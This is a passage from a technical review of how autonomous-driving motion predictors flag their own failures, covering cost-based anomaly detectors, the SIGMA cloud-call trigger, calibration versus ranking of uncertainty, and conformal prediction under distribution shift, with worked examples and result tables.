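The engineer chooses n. With n = 0, the actual cost has to reach the highest cost among the samples. Computing the costs takes about 1 ms, and comparing them adds less than 0.1 ms.

The threshold therefore comes from the predictor's own distribution and changes from moment to moment. A dangerous situation is not flagged if the predictor forecast it, because the planner could already allow for it.

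Like the monitors based on change detection, the detector can warn only after the other car has moved. But it checks the cost at every step, so it does not have to wait for the forecast to end.

### Two cars and ten samples

In an invented example, the cost of a road user is 10 divided by its gap in meters to the automated car. The predictor draws ten samples for each of two cars, and n is 0. Car A is on the far side of a barrier and brakes unexpectedly. Car B is in the next lane and starts to merge.

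| | Car A, behind a barrier | Car B, merging |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted gaps, ten samples | 20 to 29 m | 1.8 to 2.7 m |
| Actual gap | 38 m | 1.0 m |
| Error, from the middle of the samples | 13.5 m | 1.25 m |
| Highest predicted cost | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| Actual cost | 0.26 | 10.0 |
| Failure by a 2 m error limit? | yes | no |
| Flag from the cost detector? | no | yes |

If one of the ten samples had shown car B merging to within 0.9 m, the highest predicted cost would have been 11.1 and the detector would not have raised a flag. That would be correct if the planner had allowed for that merge, but if it had treated the merge as one unlikely outcome in ten and driven on, the car would be in the same danger as before, with no alarm.

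This calculation ignores the barrier. The detector leaves car A unflagged only because the car ended up farther away than predicted. If it had accelerated and drawn level, the gap would have shrunk and the detector would have raised a false alarm. None of the seven terms in Farid's cost function is specifically about barriers either. An engineer has to put that kind of knowledge into the cost function, because the relevance of the flags depends on it.

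*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) makes the same choice explicit for world models, which predict how a whole scene will change. It averages the squared errors of the predicted quantities using weights that someone has to supply, with zero for irrelevant quantities.

### A threshold that needs no data

Farid and colleagues call an actual cost an anomaly if it lies in the top share p of the predictor's distribution of costs, for instance the top 5 percent. The detector sees only M samples from that distribution, so it can misjudge where the top 5 percent begins. Suppose the actual cost lies exactly on the boundary. Each sample then has a probability p of being higher, and the detector raises a flag if no more than n samples are. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

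false-positive bound = Σ C(M, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(M − i), for i from 0 to n

false-negative bound = 1 − false-positive bound

Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to pick i samples out of M. An engineer chooses p and a tolerable error rate, then solves for M and n. This data-free calibration doesn't need the labelled failures that the object detector of Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues required, or even the recordings of normal driving that Grewal and colleagues used.

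The next table applies the formula to 59 samples and p = 5 percent.

| n | False-positive bound | False-negative bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| 6 | 97.3% | 2.7% |

The two bounds always add to 100 percent, so only one can be useful at a time. Both describe the worst case, in which the cost is right at the boundary, and the detector does much better elsewhere. With n = 6, if a fifth of the distribution exceeds the cost, the detector raises a false alarm only about 3.5 percent of the time. Farid and colleagues therefore regard the trade-off as a weakness of their analysis, not of the detector.

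The bounds define errors narrowly. A false positive is a cost that falls in the top 5 percent of the samples but not of the predictor's full distribution. The theorem does not cover whether that distribution is right or whether a person would call the situation dangerous. Even with a perfect predictor, 5 percent of actual costs will fall in the top 5 percent of its predicted distribution.

The false-positive bound does not by itself limit the chance that a raised flag is wrong, although Farid and colleagues also interpret it that way. That chance also depends on how common anomalies are, as it did for the object detector.

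### Tests on nuPlan and nuScenes

The main test used 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a driving dataset with a simulator in which other road users react to the automated car. Trajectron++ supplied the forecasts. The researchers divided the scenarios into 2,568 forecast windows and labelled each by hand from plots of predicted and actual paths, without looking at planning costs. They marked 3.5 percent of the windows, or about 90, as task-relevant failures. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) defines harmful errors using measurements instead of hand labels, including clearance and road boundaries.

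Farid and colleagues compared their detector with five others:

- Two "cost degradation" tests look for a statistical shift in the planning costs.
- A time-to-collision monitor flags any road user that would hit the car too soon at its current speed and heading.
- A reachability monitor flags any situation in which another driver could cause a collision by trying to.
- A likelihood monitor flags any road user whose actual movement was improbable under the forecast.

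The error rates below are for each detector's best threshold, chosen on the test data. The last column follows from those rates and the 3.5 percent share of failures.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmless windows flagged | Failures missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid's cost detector | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Partial cost degradation | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% | 16% |
| Uniform cost degradation | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 23% |
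| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 15% |
| Reachability | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Likelihood | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% | 6% |

The likelihood monitor checks only whether the forecast was wrong, and it does far worse than all the others. Even time to collision, which needs no learned forecast, beats it easily. The three detectors that use planning costs perform fairly similarly, so most of the improvement seems to come from measuring cost, and less from the particular threshold rule. The comparison includes no uncertainty score, such as entropy or ensemble disagreement, so it does not show how much better the cost detector is than the flags in the earlier sections.

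The data-free settings did reasonably well:

| Setting | Harmless windows flagged | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost detector, false-negative bound below 5% | 4.2% | 13.9% |
| Cost detector, false-positive bound below 5% | 3.4% | 28.8% |
| Flag if any of four detectors does | 15.2% | 8.7% |
| Flag only if all four do | 1.5% | 61.6% |

In the top row, 13.9 percent of failures were missed, well above the guaranteed bound of 5 percent. Farid and colleagues attribute this to the definition of an anomaly. A person looking at the plots marked situations as failures even when their costs were well below the predictor's top 5 percent, and the best threshold in hindsight was roughly the top 35 percent. A small labelled dataset would help to choose p, as they point out, but the calibration would then no longer be data-free.

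The second test used 3,890 windows of human driving from nuPlan and nuScenes, none of which contained a collision. The likelihood monitor flagged 58.5 percent of the windows, and the cost detector flagged 5.4 or 6.4 percent, depending on the setting. One of the cost detector's flags was for a pedestrian at a crosswalk who moved quickly toward the car when the predictor expected them to stand still. The windows have no failure labels, so these percentages are not error rates, but they do show how often a likelihood threshold can count a forecast as wrong in drives without a collision.

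### If the predicted distribution is wrong

The threshold is only as good as the distribution behind it. Suppose that actual costs follow a bell curve, and that the predictor gets the center right but the spread wrong. The threshold for its top 5 percent then marks a different share of ordinary moments:

| Predicted spread | Ordinary costs above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Twice the real spread | 0.05% |
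| Correct | 5% |
| Half the real spread | 21% |
| A quarter of the real spread | 34% |

A distribution that is too narrow therefore produces false alarms. If the samples for car B had all put the gap between 2.20 and 2.29 m, a harmless drift to 2.0 m would have raised a flag. A distribution that is too wide produces missed failures. An error in the distribution's center can be worse than either. If actual costs are on average two standard deviations higher than predicted, about 64 percent exceed the threshold.

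An uncertainty score misses a forecast that is confident but wrong. The cost detector catches it if the outcome is dangerous, because the forecast's confidence gives the detector a low threshold that such an outcome easily exceeds.

The predicted costs in the nuPlan tests seem to have been too high. If the predicted distribution had been accurate, at least about 35 percent of the windows should have contained a cost in its top 35 percent, and probably more, since each window covers several time steps and road users. Judging from the error rates, the detector flagged only about 11 percent of windows at that setting. One possible reason is that the simulated road users kept out of the car's way, while some of the sampled trajectories did not. The predictor's overestimates may therefore partly explain the low false-alarm rate.

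The distribution failed in the other direction in Nakamura and colleagues' simulator, where Farid's method flagged all 96 drives. Their predictor, AgentFormer, had been trained on nuScenes, and its ADE rose from 0.37 m there to more than 0.6 m among the simulated drivers. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that this shift made the predicted rewards very different from the real ones. The length of the drives may also have contributed. Each 20-second drive included many checks, so if a single flag marked the whole drive, a few false alarms per drive would be enough to flag them all.

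A new city could have the same effect. Malinin and colleagues reported a cNLL of 59.64 in Moscow and 98.54 in the unfamiliar cities for a single cloning network on the Shifts development data, yet the uncertainty scores were nearly the same in both. Forecasts that get worse without getting wider would cause Farid's detector to raise many false alarms.

Regret avoids this dependence because it uses what the other road users actually did. Nakamura and colleagues also rescale it, since rewards are hard to compare between situations. In one of their drives, the car predicted that a stopped truck would move off, changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic. Ordinary regret was almost the same for both, at 11.4 and 11.7. The rescaling converts rewards into probabilities, so regret becomes the probability of the best plan in hindsight minus the probability of the plan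 the car chose. Rescaled regret was 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

Regret was computed from recordings after each drive, so it can identify useful training data but can't serve as an alarm. Retraining the predictor on the 20 drives with the highest regret reduced collision cost by 65 percent on difficult drives held back for testing, compared with 33 percent for 20 random drives. However, the test included only three difficult drives.

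### Simulating whether an answer would change the plan

A car can also assess in advance whether resolving an uncertainty would improve its plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) uses this assessment to decide when a car should call a large vision-language model in the cloud, which recognizes unusual objects better than the car's own software but takes time to reply. The uncertainty is about what an object is and exactly where it is, not where it will go.

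Their system, SIGMA, first marks an object as unknown if the onboard detector's confidence is below 0.8. Like other planners that take uncertainty as an input, SIGMA's planner enlarges each obstacle to cover the positions it might occupy, which gives a cautious plan with cost J₀. The system then draws plausible positions for the objects, plans again for each draw at a cost J, and averages the relative savings:

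expected planning gain = average of (J₀ − J) / J₀

Suppose the cautious plan scores 10, where lower is better, because a trash can might stick out into the lane. If the four new plans score 10, 10, 6 and 6, the gain is 0.2. For a strange object on a distant sidewalk, all four would score 10 and the gain would be zero, however uncertain the detector was. SIGMA calls the cloud only if the gain is large enough after subtracting penalties for the call and the delay, and only if the reply is expected to arrive before the car reaches the object.

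The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator against a car that never calls the cloud and one that calls at fixed intervals.

| Test | No calls | Fixed intervals | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m route, four unknown objects | 25.9 s | 24.1 s | 22.4 s |
| Slower drive, no unknown objects | 42.5 s | 42.3 s | 43.0 s |
| Slower drive, one unknown object | 48.1 s | 44.0 s | 44.9 s |
| Slower drive, two unknown objects | 55.4 s | 47.6 s | 45.4 s |
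| Crossroads with a moving unknown truck | always failed | 23.4 s | 17.3 s |

The headline claim of 50 percent fewer cloud calls comes from the 110 m route, where SIGMA made two calls and the fixed schedule made four. Part of the speed difference on that route is due to timing, since lengthening the fixed interval from 5 to 5.5 seconds cut the fixed schedule's time to 23.5 seconds and closed about a third of the gap. The 26 percent saving at the crossroads comes from a single situation, in which SIGMA's second call led the car to overtake the truck instead of following it. The preprint also reports a success rate more than 6 percent above the next best method, but with 30 runs per setting, that is about two runs.

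The most important comparison, between planning gain and a plain uncertainty threshold as the trigger for calling the cloud, is missing. Chen and colleagues argue that perception uncertainty alone is a poor reason to call the cloud, but neither baseline calls it for that reason. The tests do show that well-timed calls beat a fixed schedule when there are several unknown objects.

SIGMA also depends on its own uncertainty estimates, but a distribution that is too narrow has the opposite effect to the one it has on Farid's detector. If the sampled positions are nearly the same, so are the plans, and the gain is close to zero. The car then makes no call, and no later observation corrects the mistake. On KITTI, the estimated uncertainty correlated only moderately with the real position error (0.41). The confidence threshold caught only 61 percent of the unknown objects in the test images.

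A larger average saving makes a call more likely, so the formula mainly detects unnecessary caution. If a sampled position puts an obstacle closer than the cautious plan assumed, J is higher than J₀, which lowers the average and makes a call less likely. To detect missed failures, the formula would also need to count changes for the worse as reasons for a call. Chen and colleagues plan to extend the method to uncertain trajectories, and the merging car would be a natural test of that extension.

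## Intel's error-aligned training and the difference between calibration and ranking

Forecasts with too narrow a spread cause false alarms in Farid's detector and keep SIGMA from calling the cloud. Calibrating the predictor, so that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, can correct the spread, but it does not necessarily make a flag better at distinguishing failures from successes.

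A predictor that fails in 10 percent of cases and always reports a failure probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless for flagging failures, because they get the same score as successes, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A model can also rank its predictions perfectly while being poorly calibrated. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of two models that forecast whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95 percent of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40 percent of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on model B's 0.6 forecasts never makes a mistake, although model B's stated probabilities are far off.

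The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n predictions into bins by their stated confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Model A has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Model B has an ECE of 0.4 and an AUROC of 1.

### Six predictions, three sets of scores

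In an invented example, three of six predictions fail. Each score is a stated probability of failure.

| Prediction | Outcome | Raw score | Rescaled score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | failure | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | correct | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | failure | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | correct | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 6 | correct | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

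The raw scores are too low. Two of the three predictions at 0.30 fail, and so does one of the three at 0.10. The rescaled score, 1/6 + 5/3 × the raw score, matches these failure rates and keeps the predictions in the same order.

A fixed threshold needs a justification, such as how much harm a flag does compared with an unflagged failure. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard rule. If each flag does c times as much harm as an unflagged failure, flagging every prediction whose true probability of failure is above c minimizes expected harm. The next table uses c = 0.4.

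| | Raw score | Rescaled score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Flags above 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Failures caught | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total cost, in missed failures | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Rescaling leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the raw score never raises a flag at this threshold, while the rescaled score catches two failures. Even the constant score incurs a lower penalty than the raw score here, although it contains no information about which predictions will fail.

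An engineer could get the same three flags from the raw scores by lowering the threshold to 0.2. If the threshold is set from recorded scores, as it was for the simulated car and the object detector, a strictly increasing rescaling doesn't change which cases are flagged, because the threshold is rescaled along with the scores. Calibration matters when the threshold is a probability, such as one derived from costs.

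The rescaling has to be strictly increasing to preserve the order of the scores. Histogram binning, another calibration method, gives every score within a bin the same value. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) advises against using it for flags because it erases the order within each bin.

Calibration can also improve a flag that adds several scores, because rescaling each score separately can change the order of the sums. Suppose one detection scores 0.9 and 1 on two measures, and another scores 0.1 and 5. The second has the higher total, 5.1 to 1.9. Dividing the second measure by ten puts the first detection ahead, 1.0 to 0.6. This may partly explain why Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' flag worked much better after they had calibrated its scores and adjusted them for box size.

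### Temperature scaling

The most widely used way to calibrate a trained classifier is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw outputs z, called logits, by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

probability of class j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

Engineers fit T on examples held out from training. A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 makes them more lopsided. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

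With two classes, the larger probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, so temperature scaling cannot change how predictions rank by confidence. The ranking can change when there are more classes, as *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows with an example of three images and four classes. The same numbers could describe three cars and four maneuvers.

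| | Class probabilities at T = 1 | Largest at T = 1 | Largest at T = 0.3 | Largest at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.299 |

Prediction A is the most confident at the original temperature, but B is the most confident at T = 0.3. B's top class is twice as probable as each of its rivals, and lowering T to 0.3 raises that ratio to 10. A's top class is 1.1 times as probable as its nearest rival, and the same change raises that ratio to only about 1.5. At T = 3, C becomes more confident than B.

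These changes in ranking are usually small in practice. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate online content, treats the ranking as unchanged by temperature scaling, although fitting a single temperature cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

### A loss built from the four cells

Kose and colleagues tried to improve a motion predictor's uncertainty during training instead of rescaling it afterward. Their loss starts from the four groups of predictions: low error and certain (LC), low error and uncertain (LU), high error and certain (HC), and high error and uncertain (HU). It rewards a large share of predictions in the two desirable groups:

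aligned share = (n_LC + n_HU) / (n_LC + n_LU + n_HC + n_HU)

alignment loss = −ln (aligned share)

The aligned share is the share of predictions that a flag classifies correctly, a score that was misleading in the earlier example of a thousand predictions. The flag in that example has a loss of 0.24, but a flag that is never raised would have a lower loss of 0.11. When failures are rare, the plain count therefore favors a model that is certain about everything.

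A network cannot learn from counts directly, because training follows gradients and a count stays the same when the network's weights change slightly. Kose and colleagues replace each count with a sum of graded contributions, calculated from the scaled displacement error e and the certainty c, which lies between 0 and 1. The function tanh maps an error of zero to 0 and very large errors to nearly 1.

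| Group | Contribution of each prediction |
|---|---|
| Low error, certain (LC) | (1 − tanh e) × c |
| Low error, uncertain (LU) | (1 − tanh e) × (1 − c) |
| High error, certain (HC) | tanh e × c |
| High error, uncertain (HU) | tanh e × (1 − c) |

Two thresholds, one for error and one for certainty, still decide which group a prediction belongs to. On the Shifts data, the researchers halved each ADE and set the error threshold at 0.8, so a prediction with an ADE of up to 1.6 m counts as low-error. They measured certainty by the trajectory's log-likelihood, which mostly lay between 0 and 100, so they clipped it to that range, divided it by 100 and set the certainty threshold at 0.6.

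Two invented forecasts, both with a certainty of 0.9, show how the gradient works. The first has an ADE of 0.4 m and contributes 0.72 to the LC group. The second has an ADE of 4 m and contributes 0.87 to the HC group. The aligned share is 0.72 / 1.59, so the loss is 0.79. Lowering the second forecast's certainty to 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.66. Lowering it to 0.3 moves the forecast to the HU group and reduces the loss to zero. Reducing the 4 m error would also lower the loss, so the training changes the forecasts as well as their uncertainty.

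The alignment loss supplements the predictor's ordinary training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives the true path a high probability:

total loss = negative log-likelihood + β × alignment loss

To choose the thresholds, Kose and colleagues first trained for a few rounds without the extra term, looked at the resulting errors and log-likelihoods, and then ran a grid search. They set β to 200 so that the extra term was at least half as large as the main one. These steps must be repeated for each new task.

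### How much the ranking improved

The researchers applied the loss to the two Shifts baselines, the behavioral cloning model and the deep imitative model. The unmodified loss made the forecasts much worse. They fixed this by counting the LC group three times, which gives more weight to being accurate and certain. The last column divides the retention area by the area for random order.

| Predictor and training | Weighted ADE (m) | Retention area | Ratio to random order |
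|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ordinary loss | 1.481 | 0.416 | 0.56 |
| Cloning, plain alignment loss | 1.880 | 0.355 | 0.38 |
| Cloning, LC counted three times | 1.456 | 0.330 | 0.45 |
| Imitative, ordinary loss | 1.472 | 0.411 | 0.56 |
| Imitative, plain alignment loss | 1.697 | 0.344 | 0.41 |
| Imitative, LC counted three times | 1.403 | 0.323 | 0.46 |

The plain version raised error by 27 percent for the cloning model and 15 percent for the imitative one, although Kose and colleagues describe the error as slightly higher. The plain version also has the best ranking relative to random order, but part of that may be an artifact, since larger errors can be easier to spot. The weighted version gives up some of the ranking gain for better forecasts, which is sensible for a car. More than three quarters of the weighted version's reduction in retention area comes from better ranking rather than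 smaller errors.

The paper's main results are relative gains of 17.22 and 19.13 percent in the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and error. The next table gives the absolute values for the weighted version. A forecast counts as a failure in the AUROC if its ADE is above 1.6 m. The starting values for the imitative model on all scenes are calculated from the reported gains.

| Predictor and scenes | Correlation before | Correlation after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
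|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all | 0.482 | 0.565 | 0.763 | 0.813 |
| Cloning, shifted | 0.529 | 0.624 | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Imitative, all | 0.481 | 0.573 | 0.761 | 0.822 |
| Imitative, shifted | 0.522 | 0.620 | 0.816 | 0.838 |

In a linear fit, uncertainty accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in error before the change and 32 or 33 percent after it, an improvement that still leaves about two thirds unexplained.

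The AUROC is better evidence of ranking than the Pearson correlation, because a nonlinear rescaling of the scores can change the correlation without changing their order. Under the bell-curve conversion used for the Tsinghua results, flagging 80 percent of the cloning model's failures would also flag about 34 percent of its good forecasts, down from 43 percent. The predictor also changed, so the two figures describe somewhat different sets of failures.

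On shifted scenes, the correlations rose by 0.095 and 0.098, slightly more than on the full data, but the AUROC rose by only 0.016 and 0.022. The imitative model's retention area fell 19 percent, from 0.358 to 0.290, while its weighted ADE barely changed, from 1.523 to 1.514 m. Correlation and retention area both give more weight to large errors, whereas the AUROC depends only on whether an error is above or below 1.6 m. The training therefore probably helped most with the very large errors in the unfamiliar cities, which may well be the most important ones to flag for a planner.

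Adding the alignment loss also reduced the retention area more than using a small ensemble did. An ensemble of three cloning networks trained without the loss had a retention area of 0.384, compared with 0.330 for a single network trained with it and 0.308 for an ensemble of three trained with it.

These figures are hard to compare with those of Malinin and colleagues, whose single cloning network had an area of only 0.293 without any extra loss and a much lower error, 1.16 m compared with 1.48 m. The error in the new cities exceeded the Moscow error by 26 percent in their ensemble results but by only 3 percent in the Intel baseline. The two groups therefore probably evaluated different scenes, which makes comparisons within the Intel results safer.

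### Calibration in name

Kose and colleagues call their method uncertainty calibration and write that in a well-calibrated model, uncertainty estimates "should perfectly correlate with model error". Calibration as usually defined does not require this and generally rules it out. At the T-junction, a calibrated forecast is equally uncertain whether its best guess turns out right or wrong.

The measures reported for Shifts (correlation, AUROC and retention area) all describe how well uncertainty follows error, and none compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The results therefore support using the method to flag likely errors, but they do not show that a planner can treat the predicted probabilities as accurate.

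The extra loss could even make calibration worse. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the expected log-loss is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Adding a second term can move the best solution away from that point. The alignment loss improved the negative log-likelihood on seven of eight small regression datasets, with targets such as house prices and concrete strength, and worsened it on the other, so any such harm seems limited there. But the negative log-likelihood also reflects accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

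### Calibration methods tested on images

Methods that improve calibration don't always improve warnings of failure, and can make them worse. The main evidence comes from image classification, not driving. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several of these methods and tested how well the networks' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

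Three of the methods are common. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. The table gives results for the ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The last column shows the share of errors that a flag misses when it leaves 95 percent of correct answers unmarked.

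| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Errors missed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.850 | 45% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.840 | 41% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.829 | 45% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.842 | 46% |
| Flat minima | 0.938 | 0.872 | 40% |

On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE from 4.14 to 2.97 percent and focal loss reduced it to 1.60 percent. But none of the three calibration methods (mixup, focal loss and label smoothing) raised the AUROC on either dataset, and label smoothing lowered it by 0.089 on CIFAR-10.

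Zhu and colleagues found that these methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on correct answers as well as wrong ones, which makes the scores of the two groups overlap more. A model can still be calibrated despite this overlap. Calibration requires a fifth of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 to be wrong, but it doesn't require those wrong answers to have lower scores than the correct ones.

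The harm looks narrower in the last column of the table than in the AUROC. At a setting with few false alarms, label smoothing missed the same share of errors as ordinary training, and mixup missed slightly fewer. The loss in AUROC must therefore come from stricter settings, where an engineer accepts more false alarms to catch the remaining, more confident errors, which are the difficult ones for a car.

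Calibration and ranking can improve together. The bottom row shows the results of combining two techniques designed to find flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect its answers. One technique averages the weights from different stages of training, and the other trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights. Together they reduced the ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.50 percent and gave the highest AUROC. On artificially corrupted images, they raised the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.847.

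### Why studies of temperature scaling disagree

In their 2024 follow-up, Zhu and colleagues tested temperature scaling on three networks and both CIFAR datasets. When they fitted the temperature on held-out images, the AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.002 to 0.018. Even when they fitted it on the test images, which nobody can do in practice, the AUROC rose by at most 0.0024.

Galil and colleagues studied 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most of them. The gains were mostly in networks with a fitted T below 1, while those with a T above 1 tended to get worse.

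This difference may explain much of the disagreement. A T below 1 corrects underconfidence. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) compares more than 20 post-training methods of adjusting confidence across 84 ImageNet classifiers, and it also links underconfidence with the networks that are easiest to improve. The CIFAR networks were overconfident, so they probably needed a T above 1.

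Rabanser and Papernot take a middle position, accepting that temperature scaling can reorder predictions and bring small gains but arguing that a large improvement requires new information about each case. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made three kinds of network better calibrated but left their ranking of errors almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most.

They also describe a test for whether a model's confidence could rank its errors better. An engineer trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model ranks them clearly better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. Wiederer and colleagues' error module is in effect a version of this test on driving data. It ranked errors only slightly better than the predictor's own likelihood did, but far better than the average path confidence. The predictor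 already contained most of the information needed to rank its errors, and the choice of score determined how much of that information the warning used.

For a motion predictor that outputs bell curves, the nearest equivalent of temperature scaling is to widen every curve by the same factor. This raises the entropy of every forecast by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking. Widening the curves could still reduce the false alarms that Farid's detector raises when the predicted distribution is too narrow. But a factor fitted on data from Moscow may be too small for Tel Aviv, where Malinin and colleagues' forecasts got worse without becoming noticeably less certain.

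## A 90 percent coverage guarantee tested on turning vehicles

Conformal prediction guarantees a chosen average coverage, which is how often the true position falls inside the predicted region. Widening every forecast by a fitted factor makes a predictor less overconfident but gives no such guarantee. Conformal prediction works with any predictor and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, but it requires new cases to resemble the recorded ones. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this condition by setting the region from cars driving straight and testing it on cars that turned, and coverage fell from 90 percent to 67 percent.

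### From held-out errors to a radius

The usual version, split conformal prediction, takes five steps:

1. Set aside K recorded cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Run the predictor on each case and measure its error, such as the distance between the predicted and actual final position.
3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest.
4. For 90 percent coverage, take the error at position 0.9 × (K + 1), rounded up. This is the radius.
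5. Draw a circle of that radius around every new forecast.

With 19 errors, the radius is the 18th smallest error, and with 1,000 it is the 901st. With fewer than nine, the required position is past the end of the list, so only an infinite radius keeps the guarantee.

The reasoning behind step 4 is that if a new case comes from the same source as the 1,000 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the 901 smallest is 901/1,001, or just over 90 percent. Only the order of the errors matters, so the guarantee holds even for a bad predictor, although its circle will be larger.

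### Six seconds at constant velocity

Long and colleagues used 49,787 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Their predictor is a simple physics model that assumes each vehicle will keep its current speed and heading for six seconds. Its median final error is 9.4 m, and a tenth of its errors exceed 23.8 m. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 1,000 trajectories at random for calibration and tested the resulting circle on the rest.

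Average coverage was 90.1 percent, in line with the guaranteed 90 percent, and the average radius was 24.0 m. A planner that had to stay out of a circle 48 m across would have almost no room to move, though a learned predictor would need a smaller circle.

The 90 percent is also an average over calibration sets. A set that happens to contain too few large errors gives a radius that is too small. Only 55 percent of the 1,000 calibration sets produced a circle that covered at least 90 percent of the test cases, although most of the others probably missed by only a point or two. Because an engineer has just one calibration set, Long and colleagues also tested versions that take the radius from a slightly higher position in the sorted list, so that at least nine calibration sets in ten should reach 90 percent coverage. The tightest version raised the radius to 24.8 m and the success rate to 89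 percent. A more cautious version had a radius of 26.8 m and succeeded every time.

For this stricter guarantee, an engineer needs at least 29 calibration cases to be 95 percent sure of reaching 90 percent coverage, 299 for 99 percent coverage and 2,995 for 99.9 percent.

### From straight roads to turns

Coverage is also an average over kinds of driving. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cars go straight and 200 turn. If the circle contains 95 percent of the cars going straight and 70 percent of the turning cars, it contains 760 + 140 = 900 cars. That is exactly 90 percent, so the guarantee holds even though 30 percent of the turning cars are outside the circle.

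Long and colleagues tested two changes between calibration and use. When they calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, coverage barely changed, because the 90th-percentile error was 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. They explain that the error of a constant-velocity forecast depends on how vehicles move rather than on the city.

That result is unlikely to carry over to a neural network. The constant-velocity rule is not trained, so it learned nothing in Boston that could be wrong in Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. The trained ensemble of Malinin and colleagues made larger errors in new cities, so a radius fitted to its errors in Moscow would have been too small in those cities.

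Circles calibrated on vehicles going straight had an average radius of 20.3 m and contained only 66.9 percent of the turning vehicles. The 90th-percentile error was 20.2 m for vehicles going straight and 29.7 m for turning ones, because the forecast assumes a constant heading and continues straight when the vehicle turns. None of the 1,000 calibration sets gave 90 percent coverage of the turning vehicles.

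The test exaggerates the problem, since nobody would knowingly calibrate a car on straight roads alone, but a mixed calibration set doesn't remove it. The circle from the first experiment, which included all maneuvers, had a radius of 24.0 m, well short of the 29.7 m needed to contain 90 percent of turning vehicles. Interpolating between that point and the other known one (66.9 percent at 20.3 m) suggests that the 24.0 m circle would contain somewhat more than three quarters of them.

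### The price of restoring coverage

The paper proposes enlarging the circle to allow for a chosen amount of change in conditions. In the simpler form, the engineer assumes that no part of the error distribution will shift by more than η meters, and adds η to the radius. The other form also allows a share ρ of the cases to change by any amount, so the engineer also takes a higher position in the sorted list. Distributionally robust optimization, the second method in the paper's title, is designed for the worst error distribution within a set distance of the recorded one. In practice, it replaces the correction for an unlucky calibration set with a fixed margin in meters.

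| Correction | Radius (m) | Turning vehicles inside | Calibration sets reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 66.9% | 0% |
| η = 8 m | 31.1 | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| η = 5 m, ρ = 5%, average guarantee only | 30.2 | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| η = 5 m, ρ = 5%, stricter guarantee | 36.7 | 96.9% | 100% |
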